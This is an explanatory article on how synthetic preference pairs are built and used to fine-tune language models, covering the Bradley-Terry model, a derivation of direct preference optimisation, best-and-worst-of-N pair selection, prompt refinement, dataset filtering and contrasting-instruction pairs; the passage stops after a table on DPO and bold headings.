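# Synthetic and cross-sample preference data for fine-tuning language models

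## How preference pairs train a language model

A large language model first learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of documents. Further training, called fine-tuning, teaches it to answer questions. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce curated answers. A later stage uses preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same prompt, and the one marked as better is called the chosen response, while the other is called the rejected response.

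Comparisons suit tasks that have no single right answer. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that a rater who cannot write the ideal answer, or decide whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1, can still say with confidence which of two answers is safer or more accurate. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives much the same reason for using preference pairs to teach open-ended writing, where there is rarely only one good answer.

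The training procedure works the same way whether or not a person made the comparison. In a synthetic preference pair, a model or a rule produced the responses, the label or both. Most popular preference datasets are now synthetic, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), typically with a strong model judging the outputs of other models. An early example appears in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the method of that name. For one experiment, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues took the openings of 25,000 film reviews and sampled four continuations of each from a small language model. A sentiment classifier then picked the more positive continuation in each of the six possible pairs per opening, which produced 150,000 preference pairs without human labels.

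Developers can use such pairs in two ways. The older way is to train a reward model, which gives a prompt and response a single score, and then improve the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Reinforcement learning keeps producing new on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the model under training at or near its current state, whereas standard DPO uses a fixed set of pairs.

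The two are often combined. For writing tasks, the Index developers sampled responses from their own model, scored them with a reward model trained in-house, paired the scored responses, and then ran DPO. The full dataset had over 100,000 pairs, including pairs for other tasks, some of which were built by hand.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Both methods need an assumption about how labels arise, and nearly always it is the one that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item i has a hidden strength p_i, a positive number, and the chance that i beats j is

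P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

Write each strength as the exponential of a score, p_i = exp(r_i), and divide top and bottom by exp(r_i). The result is

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 0.731, and a lead of two points gives 0.881.

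For language models the "item" is a prompt x together with a response y, and the score is a reward r(x, y). The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with a small linear layer on top, which turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. Training looks for the parameters under which the observed labels are most probable. With y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one, that means minimising the average over all pairs of

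−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. The loss on a pair is 0.127 if the reward model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, which leaves little to correct, and 2.127 if it scores the chosen response two points below. Lambert notes that practitioners mostly make a single pass over the data because more passes lead to overfitting.

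A label records which of two responses is preferred, but not by how much. If each pair occurs once, with a hard label, the loss keeps falling as the learned gap between the responses grows, so in principle the gap could grow without limit. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, credits the smoothness of neural networks with keeping the gaps finite and roughly meaningful. That seems consistent with the paper's simulations, where the true utility was known and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on fifty comparisons learned gaps that correlated with the true gaps at about 0.5. The size of a learned gap therefore carries some information, but also a lot of noise.

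*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, describes two other failures of the assumption that more data cannot fix. First, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when a different quality decides each comparison, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. Second, annotators have different tastes, and the survey cites a result that recovering the mix requires rankings of at least three responses, because pairwise labels alone are not enough. Zhao is not very troubled by these failures. He values the model for its simple loss, which works adequately near the data it was fitted to, and does not read it as a claim that human values are scalar or logistic.

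### What within-prompt labels leave open

A preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt x. Much of the later work on synthetic pairs either makes use of this or runs into problems because of it.

Take any function f that depends on the prompt alone, and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). The margin on a pair becomes

r′(x, y_c) − r′(x, y_r) = r(x, y_c) + f(x) − r(x, y_r) − f(x) = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r).

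Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change the margin between any two of them, so the probability of every label in the dataset stays the same. One could add a hundred points to every response under one prompt and subtract fifty under the next without changing the loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove this for rankings of any length as well as for pairs. They also prove that rewards that differ only by such shifts lead to the same optimal language model under the usual reinforcement-learning objective, so the shifts are harmless when the goal is to pick the best answer to a given prompt.

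Adding the same constant to all of a prompt's scores matters when scores are compared across prompts. Lambert gives an example from rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-scoring responses. The example has five prompts with four scored responses each. Selecting the five best responses overall, rather than the best one per prompt, takes two from the third prompt and none from the fifth, whose top score is 0.6. Adding 1 to each of the fifth prompt's scores changes neither the reward model's training loss nor the per-prompt selection, but it puts all four of that prompt's responses in the overall top five.

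In the classical theory, a fixed set of competitors, such as the players in a chess league, can be scored up to one shared constant if a chain of wins leads from every competitor to every other. Preference pairs break this condition because each pair compares responses to the same prompt, so no comparison links responses to different prompts. A real reward model uses a single neural network to score responses to all prompts, and the network's tendency to treat similar inputs alike links the scores across prompts in some way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) warns that the classical results do not carry over directly to this setting. *ResponseRank* points out that if poems are compared only with poems and code only with code, the training data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

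Some developers shift the rewards by convention so that they average zero for each prompt. This makes the rewards tidier and may make reinforcement learning steadier, but it assumes that all prompts are equally well answered on average, which cannot be concluded from the labels. Measuring how well two prompts are answered relative to each other requires a cross-prompt comparison, which compares two prompt-response pairs with different prompts.

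### From the reward to direct preference optimisation

DPO rests on the same invariance, and the derivation is short enough to give in full.

Reinforcement learning against a reward model does not simply maximise the reward. A language model free to do that would drift towards whatever odd text the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore charges for distance from a reference model, a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage of training. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the language model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) the same for the reference model. For each prompt, training maximises

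E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over those same responses. The positive number β sets the price of moving away.

Both terms are averages over π, so they combine into the average of r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Since r is the same as β log exp(r/β), the reward can go inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes −β times the average of

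log[ π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

The denominator is almost a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not sum to one. Its sum is the normalising term,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_opt maximizes the objective. (Zhao derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier.) π_opt is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. A large β keeps π_opt close to the reference model, and as β approaches zero, all its probability moves to the highest-scoring responses.

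As a recipe this is of little use, because Z(x) is a sum over every response that could possibly be written. The step that makes DPO work is to read the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log[ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Then subtract the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) occurs in both and drops out:

r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = β log[ π_opt(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β log[ π_opt(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ].

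What remains contains only probabilities that language models can compute. Put this difference into the Bradley-Terry model, replace the unknown π_opt with the model under training, and the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β log[ π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x) ] − β log[ π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x) ] ).

This is the reward-model loss with β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] in place of the reward. This quantity, the implicit reward, is positive if the response has become more probable since training began and negative if it has become less probable.

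β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from every within-prompt margin, as any f(x) does. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the substitution loses no generality, since every reward function equals exactly one implicit reward up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Because probabilities must sum to one, the shift selected is the one that makes the normalising term equal to 1 for every prompt. A DPO-trained model therefore has a definite zero point for each prompt, but it is set by this requirement and not by the preference labels. The difference between rewards for two different prompts still contains the unknown β log Z(x₁) − β log Z(x₂).

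### One loss, worked through

Let β be 0.1, the default in the original paper and still the setting in the Index report three years later. Suppose that at some point in training the log-ratio of the chosen response is +2 and that of the rejected response is −1. The chosen response has become about 7.4 times as probable as it was under the reference model (e² ≈ 7.4), and the rejected one has fallen to about 37% of its old probability. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, and the margin is

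0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3.

The Bradley-Terry probability of the label is σ(0.3) = 0.574, and the loss is −log 0.574 = 0.554. Before training, both log-ratios were zero, which gave a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.693.

Because β is small here, a twentyfold rise in the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one (e³ ≈ 20) raises the label's probability only from 0.5 to 0.574. Raising it to 0.9 would take a margin of 2.2, which at β = 0.1 requires a log-ratio difference of 22. Such a large difference is more plausible for long responses, since the log-probability of a response is a sum over all its tokens.

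The gradient of the loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of β times (1 − the label's probability). In the example, the factor in parentheses is 1 − 0.574 = 0.426, down from 0.5 at the start, so the pair still has about 85% of its initial weight. A pair with a large margin in favor of the chosen response has a weight near zero. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without this weighting and found that the language model could degenerate.

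DPO's performance relative to reinforcement learning in practice is less settled than the algebra. The original paper reported that DPO's summaries of forum posts beat the human-written references about 61% of the time, as judged by GPT-4, against 57% for the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm at its best setting. The largest models in the paper had 6 billion parameters. Lambert interprets later controlled comparisons as showing that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning. He still recommends starting with DPO because it is simple and because the choice of data usually matters more than the choice of algorithm. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets, calls DPO the most widely adopted method of its kind.

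### Three parts of a reward

It helps to imagine the reward as a sum:

r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y).

Here a(x) depends only on the prompt, since some prompts draw high scores whatever the answer. The term b(y) depends only on the response and reflects qualities like good spelling, which stay the same whatever the prompt. The last term, c(x, y), is the fit between the two, which is high when the response addresses what the prompt requested. This split is an explanatory device for keeping track of which information a given comparison can supply. No reward model stores three such numbers, and the split is not unique, since moving a constant from a to b changes no reward.

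| Comparison | Difference in reward | Cancels | Remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two responses under one prompt | r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) | prompt part | response part and fit |
| One response under two prompts | r(x₁, y) − r(x₂, y) | response part | prompt part and fit |
| Different responses under different prompts | r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) | nothing | all three parts |
| Two matched pairs against the two mismatched ones | r(x₁, y₁) + r(x₂, y₂) − r(x₁, y₂) − r(x₂, y₁) | prompt part and response part | fit only |

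The top row is the ordinary preference pair. The other rows use prompt-level signal, meaning information that comes from changing or comparing prompts. In the bottom row, y₁ was written for x₁ and y₂ for x₂, and each also appears as a mismatched response under the other prompt.

A toy example with two prompts and two responses puts numbers on this:

| | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 5 | 3 |
| x₂ | 1 | 4 |

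Under x₁, response y₁ scores 2 points higher than y₂, and under x₂, y₂ scores 3 points higher than y₁. Response y₁ scores 4 points higher under x₁ than under x₂, and y₂ scores 1 point higher under x₂ than under x₁. The scores of the matched pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), total 9, and those of the mismatched pairs total 4, a difference of 5.

Both (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁) are the worse answer to their own prompt, but the first scores 3 and the second scores 1. If these were the true scores, the Bradley-Terry model would give (x₁, y₂) an 88% chance of winning a direct comparison. A dataset of within-prompt pairs marks both as rejected and doesn't record the difference between their scores.

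The split is definite if each part is measured as a deviation from the table's averages. The overall average is 3.25. Prompt x₁ contributes +0.75 and x₂ −0.75, response y₁ contributes −0.25 and y₂ +0.25, and the fit contributes +1.25 for each matched pair and −1.25 for each mismatched one. Both losers fit their prompts equally badly, so the 2-point difference between them comes only from the prompts, which account for 1.5 points, and the responses, which account for 0.5.

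That 1.5 is the part that within-prompt labels cannot determine. Adding 3 to both rewards under x₂ changes the bottom row to 4 and 7. The response y₂ still wins by 3 under x₂, so the probability of every within-prompt label is unchanged. But the reward for (x₂, y₁) is now 1 higher than the reward for (x₁, y₂), which reverses the order of the two losers. The four-way difference is still 5 because each prompt appears once on each side. Z(x) cancels from this difference in DPO for the same reason.

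The four-way difference is also the sum of the two within-prompt gaps, 2 and 3. Ordinary pairs would contain it if the dataset tested the same two responses under both prompts, but ordinary datasets compare two responses to x₁ with each other. Both responses are usually more or less on topic, so the difference in fit may be small, and much of the label can then depend on the response part. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the label does not record which quality decided the comparison, and that a Bradley-Terry model tends to pick up surface features that matter nearly everywhere, such as style, politeness and detail.

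The response part includes qualities that people are right to prefer under almost any prompt, such as clear grammar and an explanation that a reader can follow. It also includes length, which can give a response an unearned advantage. Comparing one response under two prompts removes the effects of all three.

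## Choosing prompts and picking pairs from sampled responses

The most common way to make a synthetic preference pair is to choose a prompt, sample N responses to it from a language model, score each response, and keep two, one as chosen and one as rejected. The scorer is a model judge, meaning a reward model or another language model that rates responses in place of a person.

In *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) used a current version of the recipe to train a family of open Japanese language models. They drew most of their prompts at random from the supervised fine-tuning data and sampled four responses to each from the model they were about to train. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which leaves the model's token probabilities unadjusted, and used a cut-off to exclude the least likely tokens. An openly licensed OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored each response from 1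 to 10 for helpfulness or, on a smaller set of safety prompts, from 1 to 5 for safety. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. When responses tied, they randomly picked one chosen response from the top group and up to two rejected responses from the bottom group.

Many prompts yielded no pair. The developers kept a helpfulness pair only if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2 points, and a safety pair only if the top score was above 3 and the gap was at least 1. They also removed pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep the model from learning that longer answers are better. After filtering, the model with 8 billion parameters had 154,561 pairs and the one with 32 billion had 144,131. The datasets differ because each model wrote its own responses.

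### Weak prompts and how to repair them

If a prompt is vague or incomplete, sampling more responses may not produce a good one. Lee, Lee and Chang (2026), in *Instruction Quality Matters*, tested this on 1,500 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts with responses rated by GPT-4. They had a language model grade each prompt on clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and consistency of format, then used the grades to sort the prompts into high, middle and low groups. They sampled several responses to each prompt from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, scored them with a reward model, and recorded the best and worst scores for each prompt. Both scores were higher for high-quality prompts than for low-quality ones.

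A weak prompt can therefore make the chosen response a poorer example to learn from. It can also make the rejected response so bad that the model soon learns to tell the two apart, and the pair's weight in the DPO gradient then falls towards zero.

However, this measurement compares scores across different prompts, and labels that only compare responses to the same prompt don't determine how much the prompt itself adds to the reward. Some of the difference between the groups could come from the reward model giving higher scores to any response that follows a tidy prompt. Lee and colleagues got better evidence by rewriting weak prompts and training on the results.

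Their method starts with two responses from the model being trained. If the lower of the two rewards is below 0.13, GPT-4o grades the prompt on the seven qualities, explains each grade, and rewrites the prompt to fix the faults. The model answers the new prompt, and the cycle repeats up to three times. The two API calls cost about $0.0026 per prompt. It is unclear how many prompts fall below the threshold. The paper places 0.13 at about the top 30% of the initial rewards, which would mean at least 70% of prompts have a response below it, but elsewhere it says that about 30% of prompts are refined at this threshold.

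The offline experiments used 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The table gives length-corrected win rates, in percent, on AlpacaEval, where a model judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. SimPO is similar to DPO but uses no reference model.

| Model and method | Reward model that labelled the pairs | Original prompts | Refined prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | ArmoRM | 11.90 | 18.78 |
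| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | ArmoRM | 15.90 | 20.30 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | ArmoRM | 12.95 | 14.60 |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | ArmoRM | 16.83 | 17.40 |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | OpenAssistant | 11.71 | 13.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | OpenAssistant | 12.32 | 13.31 |

Refinement helped in every row, by between 0.6 and 6.9 points. ArmoRM was used both to choose which prompts to rewrite and to label the pairs. When a different reward model labelled the pairs, the gain for Llama with DPO fell from 6.9 points to about 2. Much of the 6.9-point gain therefore seems to depend on using the same reward model for both steps.

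Simpler methods did worse than leaving the data alone. Filtering the original data by reward lowered the Llama DPO result from 11.90 to 9.00, and plain paraphrasing of the prompts lowered it to 9.75. In a separate test, GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once, and the result was 16.23 without the detailed grades and 19.54 with them. More than half of the improvement over the original data came from having a strong model rewrite the prompts, and the rest came from the grades.

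Lee and colleagues also tried refinement in online training, where the model generates pairs, trains on them, and then generates new ones. They rewrote every prompt once before each of three rounds and compared three ways of labelling the pairs. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval rose by less than one point with all three. When the labels came from the model's own implicit reward, the uncorrected win rate rose from 18.40% to 25.53% but the corrected one rose only from 24.62% to 25.03%, which suggests that the model had mainly learned to write longer answers. Some other scores fell, often on tasks with a strict output format.

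Three people checked the reward model's decisions on 30 prompts and their responses. The method had selected half of these prompts for rewriting. It agreed with the majority of the three on whether to rewrite the prompt in 76.7% of cases, and on which response was better in 71.4%. With so few items, each figure could be off by about 15 points. A separate check found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the core of the original task. The other 11.6% still produce valid pairs because the model writes new responses to the new prompt, though they slightly change the mix of tasks in the dataset.

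Changing the task matters much more when a user is waiting for the answer. *P-Aligner* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to rewrite users' prompts before they reach the language model, which is left unchanged. GPT-4 revised each of 10,000 prompts step by step according to a fixed list of principles, and a tree search chose which revision to develop next. Each revision's score was the average reward of three responses to it. The reward model scored these responses together with the *original* prompt, so the prompt part of the reward was the same for every revision and cancelled when revisions were compared. The best and worst revisions of each prompt formed a preference pair, and DPO on these pairs trained the 3-billion-parameter rewriter.

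With the rewriter, GPT-4-turbo's win rate against GPT-4o was on average 28.35 points higher than with the best earlier rewriter, and a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model's was 8.69 points higher. The two approaches may be complementary, because training on refined prompts doesn't fix the flawed prompts that people still write.

### The best response against the worst

Pairing the best and worst responses from a pool of samples is called West-of-N, a contraction of best-of-N and worst-of-N. Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) studied it in *West-of-N* as a way to improve reward models. They first trained a base preference model on half of a human-labelled dataset. For each prompt in the other half, they sampled 64 responses at temperature 0.7 and found the best and worst through a tournament in which the base model compared two responses at a time. They then trained a new reward model on equal parts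 of human and synthetic pairs.

It may seem odd that a model can improve by studying its own labels. The method relies on the base model being more reliable about large differences than about small ones, and the paper proves a guarantee of this kind. Let P(y beats y′) be the true probability that y wins a comparison, let P̂ be the base model's estimate, and suppose that the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. As N grows without limit, the selected pair has the highest estimated probability of any pair, so for every other pair y and y′

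P(best beats worst) ≥ P̂(best beats worst) − ε ≥ P̂(y beats y′) − ε ≥ P(y beats y′) − 2ε.

If the model can produce a pair whose winner is certain, the last probability can reach 1, and the label on the selected pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which is 80% when ε is 0.1.

Both assumptions can fail. On an easy prompt, every response may be about equally good. A single ε that covers all responses, however strange, is also a strong requirement for a preference model, because searching through many samples is a good way to find the response on which the model is most wrong.

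The results for summaries of Reddit posts show how much the choice of pair matters. Each reward model picked one response from 64 samples. The win rate in the last column is how often a separately trained preference model preferred that response to an ordinary one from the fine-tuned model.

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy on human labels | Win rate of its pick from 64 |
|---|---|---|
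| Half of the human labels | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| The same, plus two random samples per prompt | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| The same, plus best against random | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| The same, plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

With only two samples, the base model must label every pair, including close calls that it often gets wrong, and the new reward model is slightly worse than the old one. Using the best and worst of 64 samples raises accuracy by 1.6 points, a relative gain of about 2.3%. Pace and colleagues compare this with the roughly 1% gain that earlier researchers got from doubling their human labels. The gains were smaller on datasets where the base model was less accurate, as expected from the theorem.

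Two filters helped further. One kept only pairs on which the base model was confident, and the other removed pairs containing responses that the language model was very unlikely to generate. Repeating the process with the improved reward model made its picks better again, but some of the accuracy gain on human labels disappeared. The human-labelled responses mostly came from other models, and Pace and colleagues conclude that accuracy on them can be a poor guide to how well a reward model will do on the responses it scores in training.

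### How the gap grows with N

If the quality of a model's responses to one prompt follows a normal distribution, the difference between two independent samples has a standard deviation √2 times that of a single response. The average size of this difference is √2 × √(2/π) = 2/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations of a single response. For larger N, numerical integration gives the expected gap between the best and worst of N responses. The expected gap between the best response and a random one of the others is half that range times N/(N − 1), because the best response lies half the range above the mean on average, and the other N − 1 responses must lie a little below the mean for all deviations to average zero.

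| N | Best against worst | Best against random |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.37 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 1.63 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 1.88 |

Increasing the number of responses from two to four widens the expected gap between best and worst by 0.93 standard deviations, while increasing it from eight to sixteen adds only 0.68. At N = 64 the expected gap is about 4.7 standard deviations. The four samples used for LLM-jp-4 give about 44% of that gap with a sixteenth as many samples. If one response in the pair is chosen at random, a larger pool widens the gap much less, because only the other response's expected score changes.

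All this assumes that the scorer measures quality exactly. Suppose instead that each score is the true quality plus an independent error, and that errors vary as much as quality does. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and at N = 16 the best and worst scores differ by an average of 3.53 × √2 ≈ 5.0. On average, half of that difference is quality and half is error. Raising N from 4 to 16 therefore increases both the quality gap and the error gap from 1.46 to 2.5. The label is right more often because the quality gap is larger. Errors that are pure noise average out over many pairs, but if the scorer consistently overrates, say, a confident tone, the two selected responses differ as much in tone as in quality, and training rewards both.

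Rare but large errors are more dangerous. If one response in fifty has a feature that earns it the top score regardless of its quality, about 8% of pools contain such a response at N = 4, about 28% at N = 16, and about 73% at N = 64. The flawed response becomes the chosen one in each of those pools, so a larger N can turn a fault in 2% of samples into a fault in most chosen responses.

Pace and colleagues discuss this danger and looked for a point at which larger pools began to hurt, but label accuracy, as judged by GPT-4, was still rising at N = 64. That result applies to their base models and response pools, and a scorer with a rare but exploitable weakness could behave differently.

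### What the selected pairs teach a reward model

Even with a perfect scorer, it is not obvious what reward the Bradley-Terry loss learns from pairs selected this way. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an exact answer for a simplified case in which the chosen and rejected responses come from separate draws.

Let C(y) be the probability that y turns up as the chosen response to a prompt, and R(y) the probability that it turns up as the rejected one. If the two draws are independent, then among comparisons between y and y′ the odds that y is the chosen one are

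C(y)R(y′) / [C(y′)R(y)].

The logarithm of these odds is log[C(y)/R(y)] − log[C(y′)/R(y′)]. This is a difference between two scores, as the Bradley-Terry model requires, so the learned reward is log[C(y)/R(y)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Now let the chosen response be the best of N, and let the rejected response be an ordinary sample. Write F(y) for the share of the model's responses that are no better than y. The best of N samples is y or worse if all N are, which has probability F(y)^N. From this it follows that, when any single response is improbable, C(y)/R(y) is close to N·F(y)^(N−1), and the learned reward is roughly

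(N − 1) log F(y) + a constant.

At N = 4, the learned reward puts a response at the 90th percentile 3 × log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 1.8 points above one at the median. At N = 16, the gap is about 8.8 points. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned reward orders the responses correctly, but the size of a gap depends on N and on how many responses lie between the two, not on how much better one really is. If the rejected response is the worst of a separate, independent sample of N responses, the formula for the reward becomes (N − 1) log[F(y)/(1 − F(y))], and the gap at N = 4 is 6.6 points.

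In practice, both responses come from the same pool, so they are not independent. With a perfect scorer, the better response then always wins, and the labels alone no longer keep the learned gaps finite. For reward models with bounded scores, the paper proves that the learned gaps approach those of the simplified case as N grows. The remaining difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/(N − 1) when the best response is paired with a random one, and exponentially when it is paired with the worst.

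Every gap in the target reward thus grows in proportion to N, and wide gaps are easier to learn from few examples. But a larger N also means that the data cover fewer kinds of comparison. As N grows, best-against-ordinary pairs increasingly compare the single top response with everything else, and best-against-worst pairs repeat the same two extremes, so the data contain hardly any comparisons between two middling responses. The paper measures this coverage with a quantity it calls connectivity, which it shows can shrink exponentially in N.

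Developers should use a larger N when labels are scarce, so that each pair is more informative, and a smaller N when labels are plentiful, so that they can use the saved computation to create more pairs. If they can influence which responses the model generates, they should aim for more that fall between the kinds the reward model will later have to tell apart. For safety, these are mediocre but not dangerous responses, which fall between harmful and acceptable ones.

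The first rule takes more comparisons than Pukdee and colleagues estimate. They write that a tournament finds the best of N responses with about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Each comparison eliminates one response, so finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, not 4. If people make the comparisons, a large N may use up the labels it was meant to save.

The predicted trade-off appeared clearly on artificial data. A larger N did better with few pairs, but from 8,192 pairs upwards N = 2 matched or beat it, and at 131,072 pairs N = 2 led N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, with responses from a Llama 3.1 model, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The N = 2 setting needed four times as many labelled pairs but half as many generated responses. In the UltraFeedback experiments, smaller pools caught up with larger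 ones but never overtook them. Pairing the best response with the worst beat pairing it with a random one when pairs were few, and the two methods were about equal when pairs were plentiful. In these experiments on N, the reward that picked the pairs also defined the right answers in the test, so the results don't show how a larger N performs when the scorer makes mistakes.

The third rule has weaker support. For safety prompts, adding low-scoring responses raised accuracy and adding high-scoring ones lowered it, as predicted. For school mathematics, the best results came from removing middle-scoring responses, even though the rule's general advice for reasoning tasks is to generate many near-misses. The researchers' explanation is that their model's responses were already stronger than the wrong answers in the test. This is plausible, but they could only know it after looking at the scores.

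### Filtering pairs that already exist

Developers often start from a dataset that somebody else has made, so they select pairs by discarding the ones they don't want. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method for this. Before each pass through the data, the model being trained writes one response to every prompt. If a reward model scores this response above the pair's chosen response, the method permanently drops the pair, because the model being trained has nothing good left to learn from it. The new response is used only for this comparison and is not added to the training data.

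The argument for judging a pair by its chosen response is that probabilities must sum to one. If DPO lowers the probability of a good response that was mislabeled, the model can still produce many other good responses, but raising the probability of a bad response takes some away from the good ones. In experiments with a 160-million-parameter model, the quality of the responses in the dataset affected DPO more than it affected reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the filter improved DPO's results on a dataset of mixed quality. Because the filter relies on one sampled response, an unusually good sample can eliminate a useful pair. But it only compares responses to the same prompt, where a reward model's scores are most trustworthy.

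*When Data is the Algorithm* applies filtering to much larger collections. It audits five public DPO datasets, including UltraFeedback and TuluDPO, which was the strongest on average. A language model graded the prompts for quality and difficulty, and an independent reward model scored both responses in every pair. In four of the datasets, the reward model's scores matched only 70–80% of the labels. The match rate was higher in the fifth, which contains only programming tasks, where errors are easier to spot.

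Agreement of 70–80% between a reward model and the labels is about what one would see if the labels were mostly correct and the reward model made its usual errors, so it does not show that a quarter of the labels are mistakes. The base preference models in *West-of-N* agreed with held-out human labels 67–73% of the time, and ArmoRM agreed with Lee and colleagues' annotators in 71.4% of cases. Many of the disputed pairs may also contain two nearly identical responses, for which either label would do.

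The audit also found that better prompts tended to have chosen responses with higher rewards. This is consistent with the results of Lee and colleagues, but both findings share the weakness of comparing scores across prompts.

The researchers built a new mixture, UltraMix, from the audited datasets. The first version kept only pairs with a good or excellent prompt and a label that the reward model confirmed. The chosen response also had to score above the bottom quarter of its dataset, or in the top fifth for the programming dataset. A Llama 3.1 model trained on the remaining 170,000 pairs averaged 54.16 on 14 benchmarks, barely above the 53.96 it averaged with TuluDPO, and it was worse at programming and following instructions. The filters had removed too many ordinary requests for information and reasoning. The researchers put back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs, and then another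 3,000 pairs with high rewards but prompts of only average quality.

The final dataset has 190,000 pairs and is 30% smaller than TuluDPO. The Llama model's average rose to 56.04, and a Qwen 2.5 model reached 62.05, compared with 59.56 with TuluDPO. UltraMix also came first on six other models, beating TuluDPO by 1.1 to 1.9 points. Applying the filters for quality, reward and task type separately did not produce the same improvement. The size of the gain is harder to judge because the researchers chose the additional pairs after seeing where the first version fell short, then tested on the same benchmarks.

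## Building pairs whose better response is known in advance

Picking the best and worst of many samples requires a scorer, and the scorer's mistakes end up in the pairs. A developer can avoid using a scorer by generating the two responses with different methods, one of which usually gives better answers, and labeling that method's response as preferred. The label is wrong when the weaker method happens to give the better answer, but the bigger problem is that the two methods' responses usually differ in more than quality.

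### Contrasting instructions

The cheapest method is to have one model answer the same prompt twice, first with instructions to answer well and then with instructions to answer badly, and mark the first response as chosen. The developer leaves these instructions out of the training pair and keeps only the original prompt with the two responses. For example, if the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, the model might write "Blot the stain, soak the shirt in cold water with a little detergent, then wash it" when told to be helpful, and "Just buy a new shirt" when told to be unhelpful.

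Yang, Klein and colleagues introduced the method in *RLCD* (2023), short for reinforcement learning from contrast distillation. They trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. They argued that two responses to the same instruction are often about equally good, which makes a judge's labels noisy, while opposite instructions make the difference in quality larger. They reported better results than with a model judge on harmlessness, helpfulness and writing story outlines. In a self-rewarding variant, the model writes one response that should deserve 10 out of 10 and another that should deserve a lower score, so the developer can choose the size of the gap.

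Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran a small experiment that shows what DPO does with pairs like these. They defined a response's quality as the number of bold section headings in it. Every training prompt asked for bolded sections, but to generate the responses, they asked a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model for an exact number, such as two or three, and checked the count with a script. They then trained the same model on these responses.

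| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

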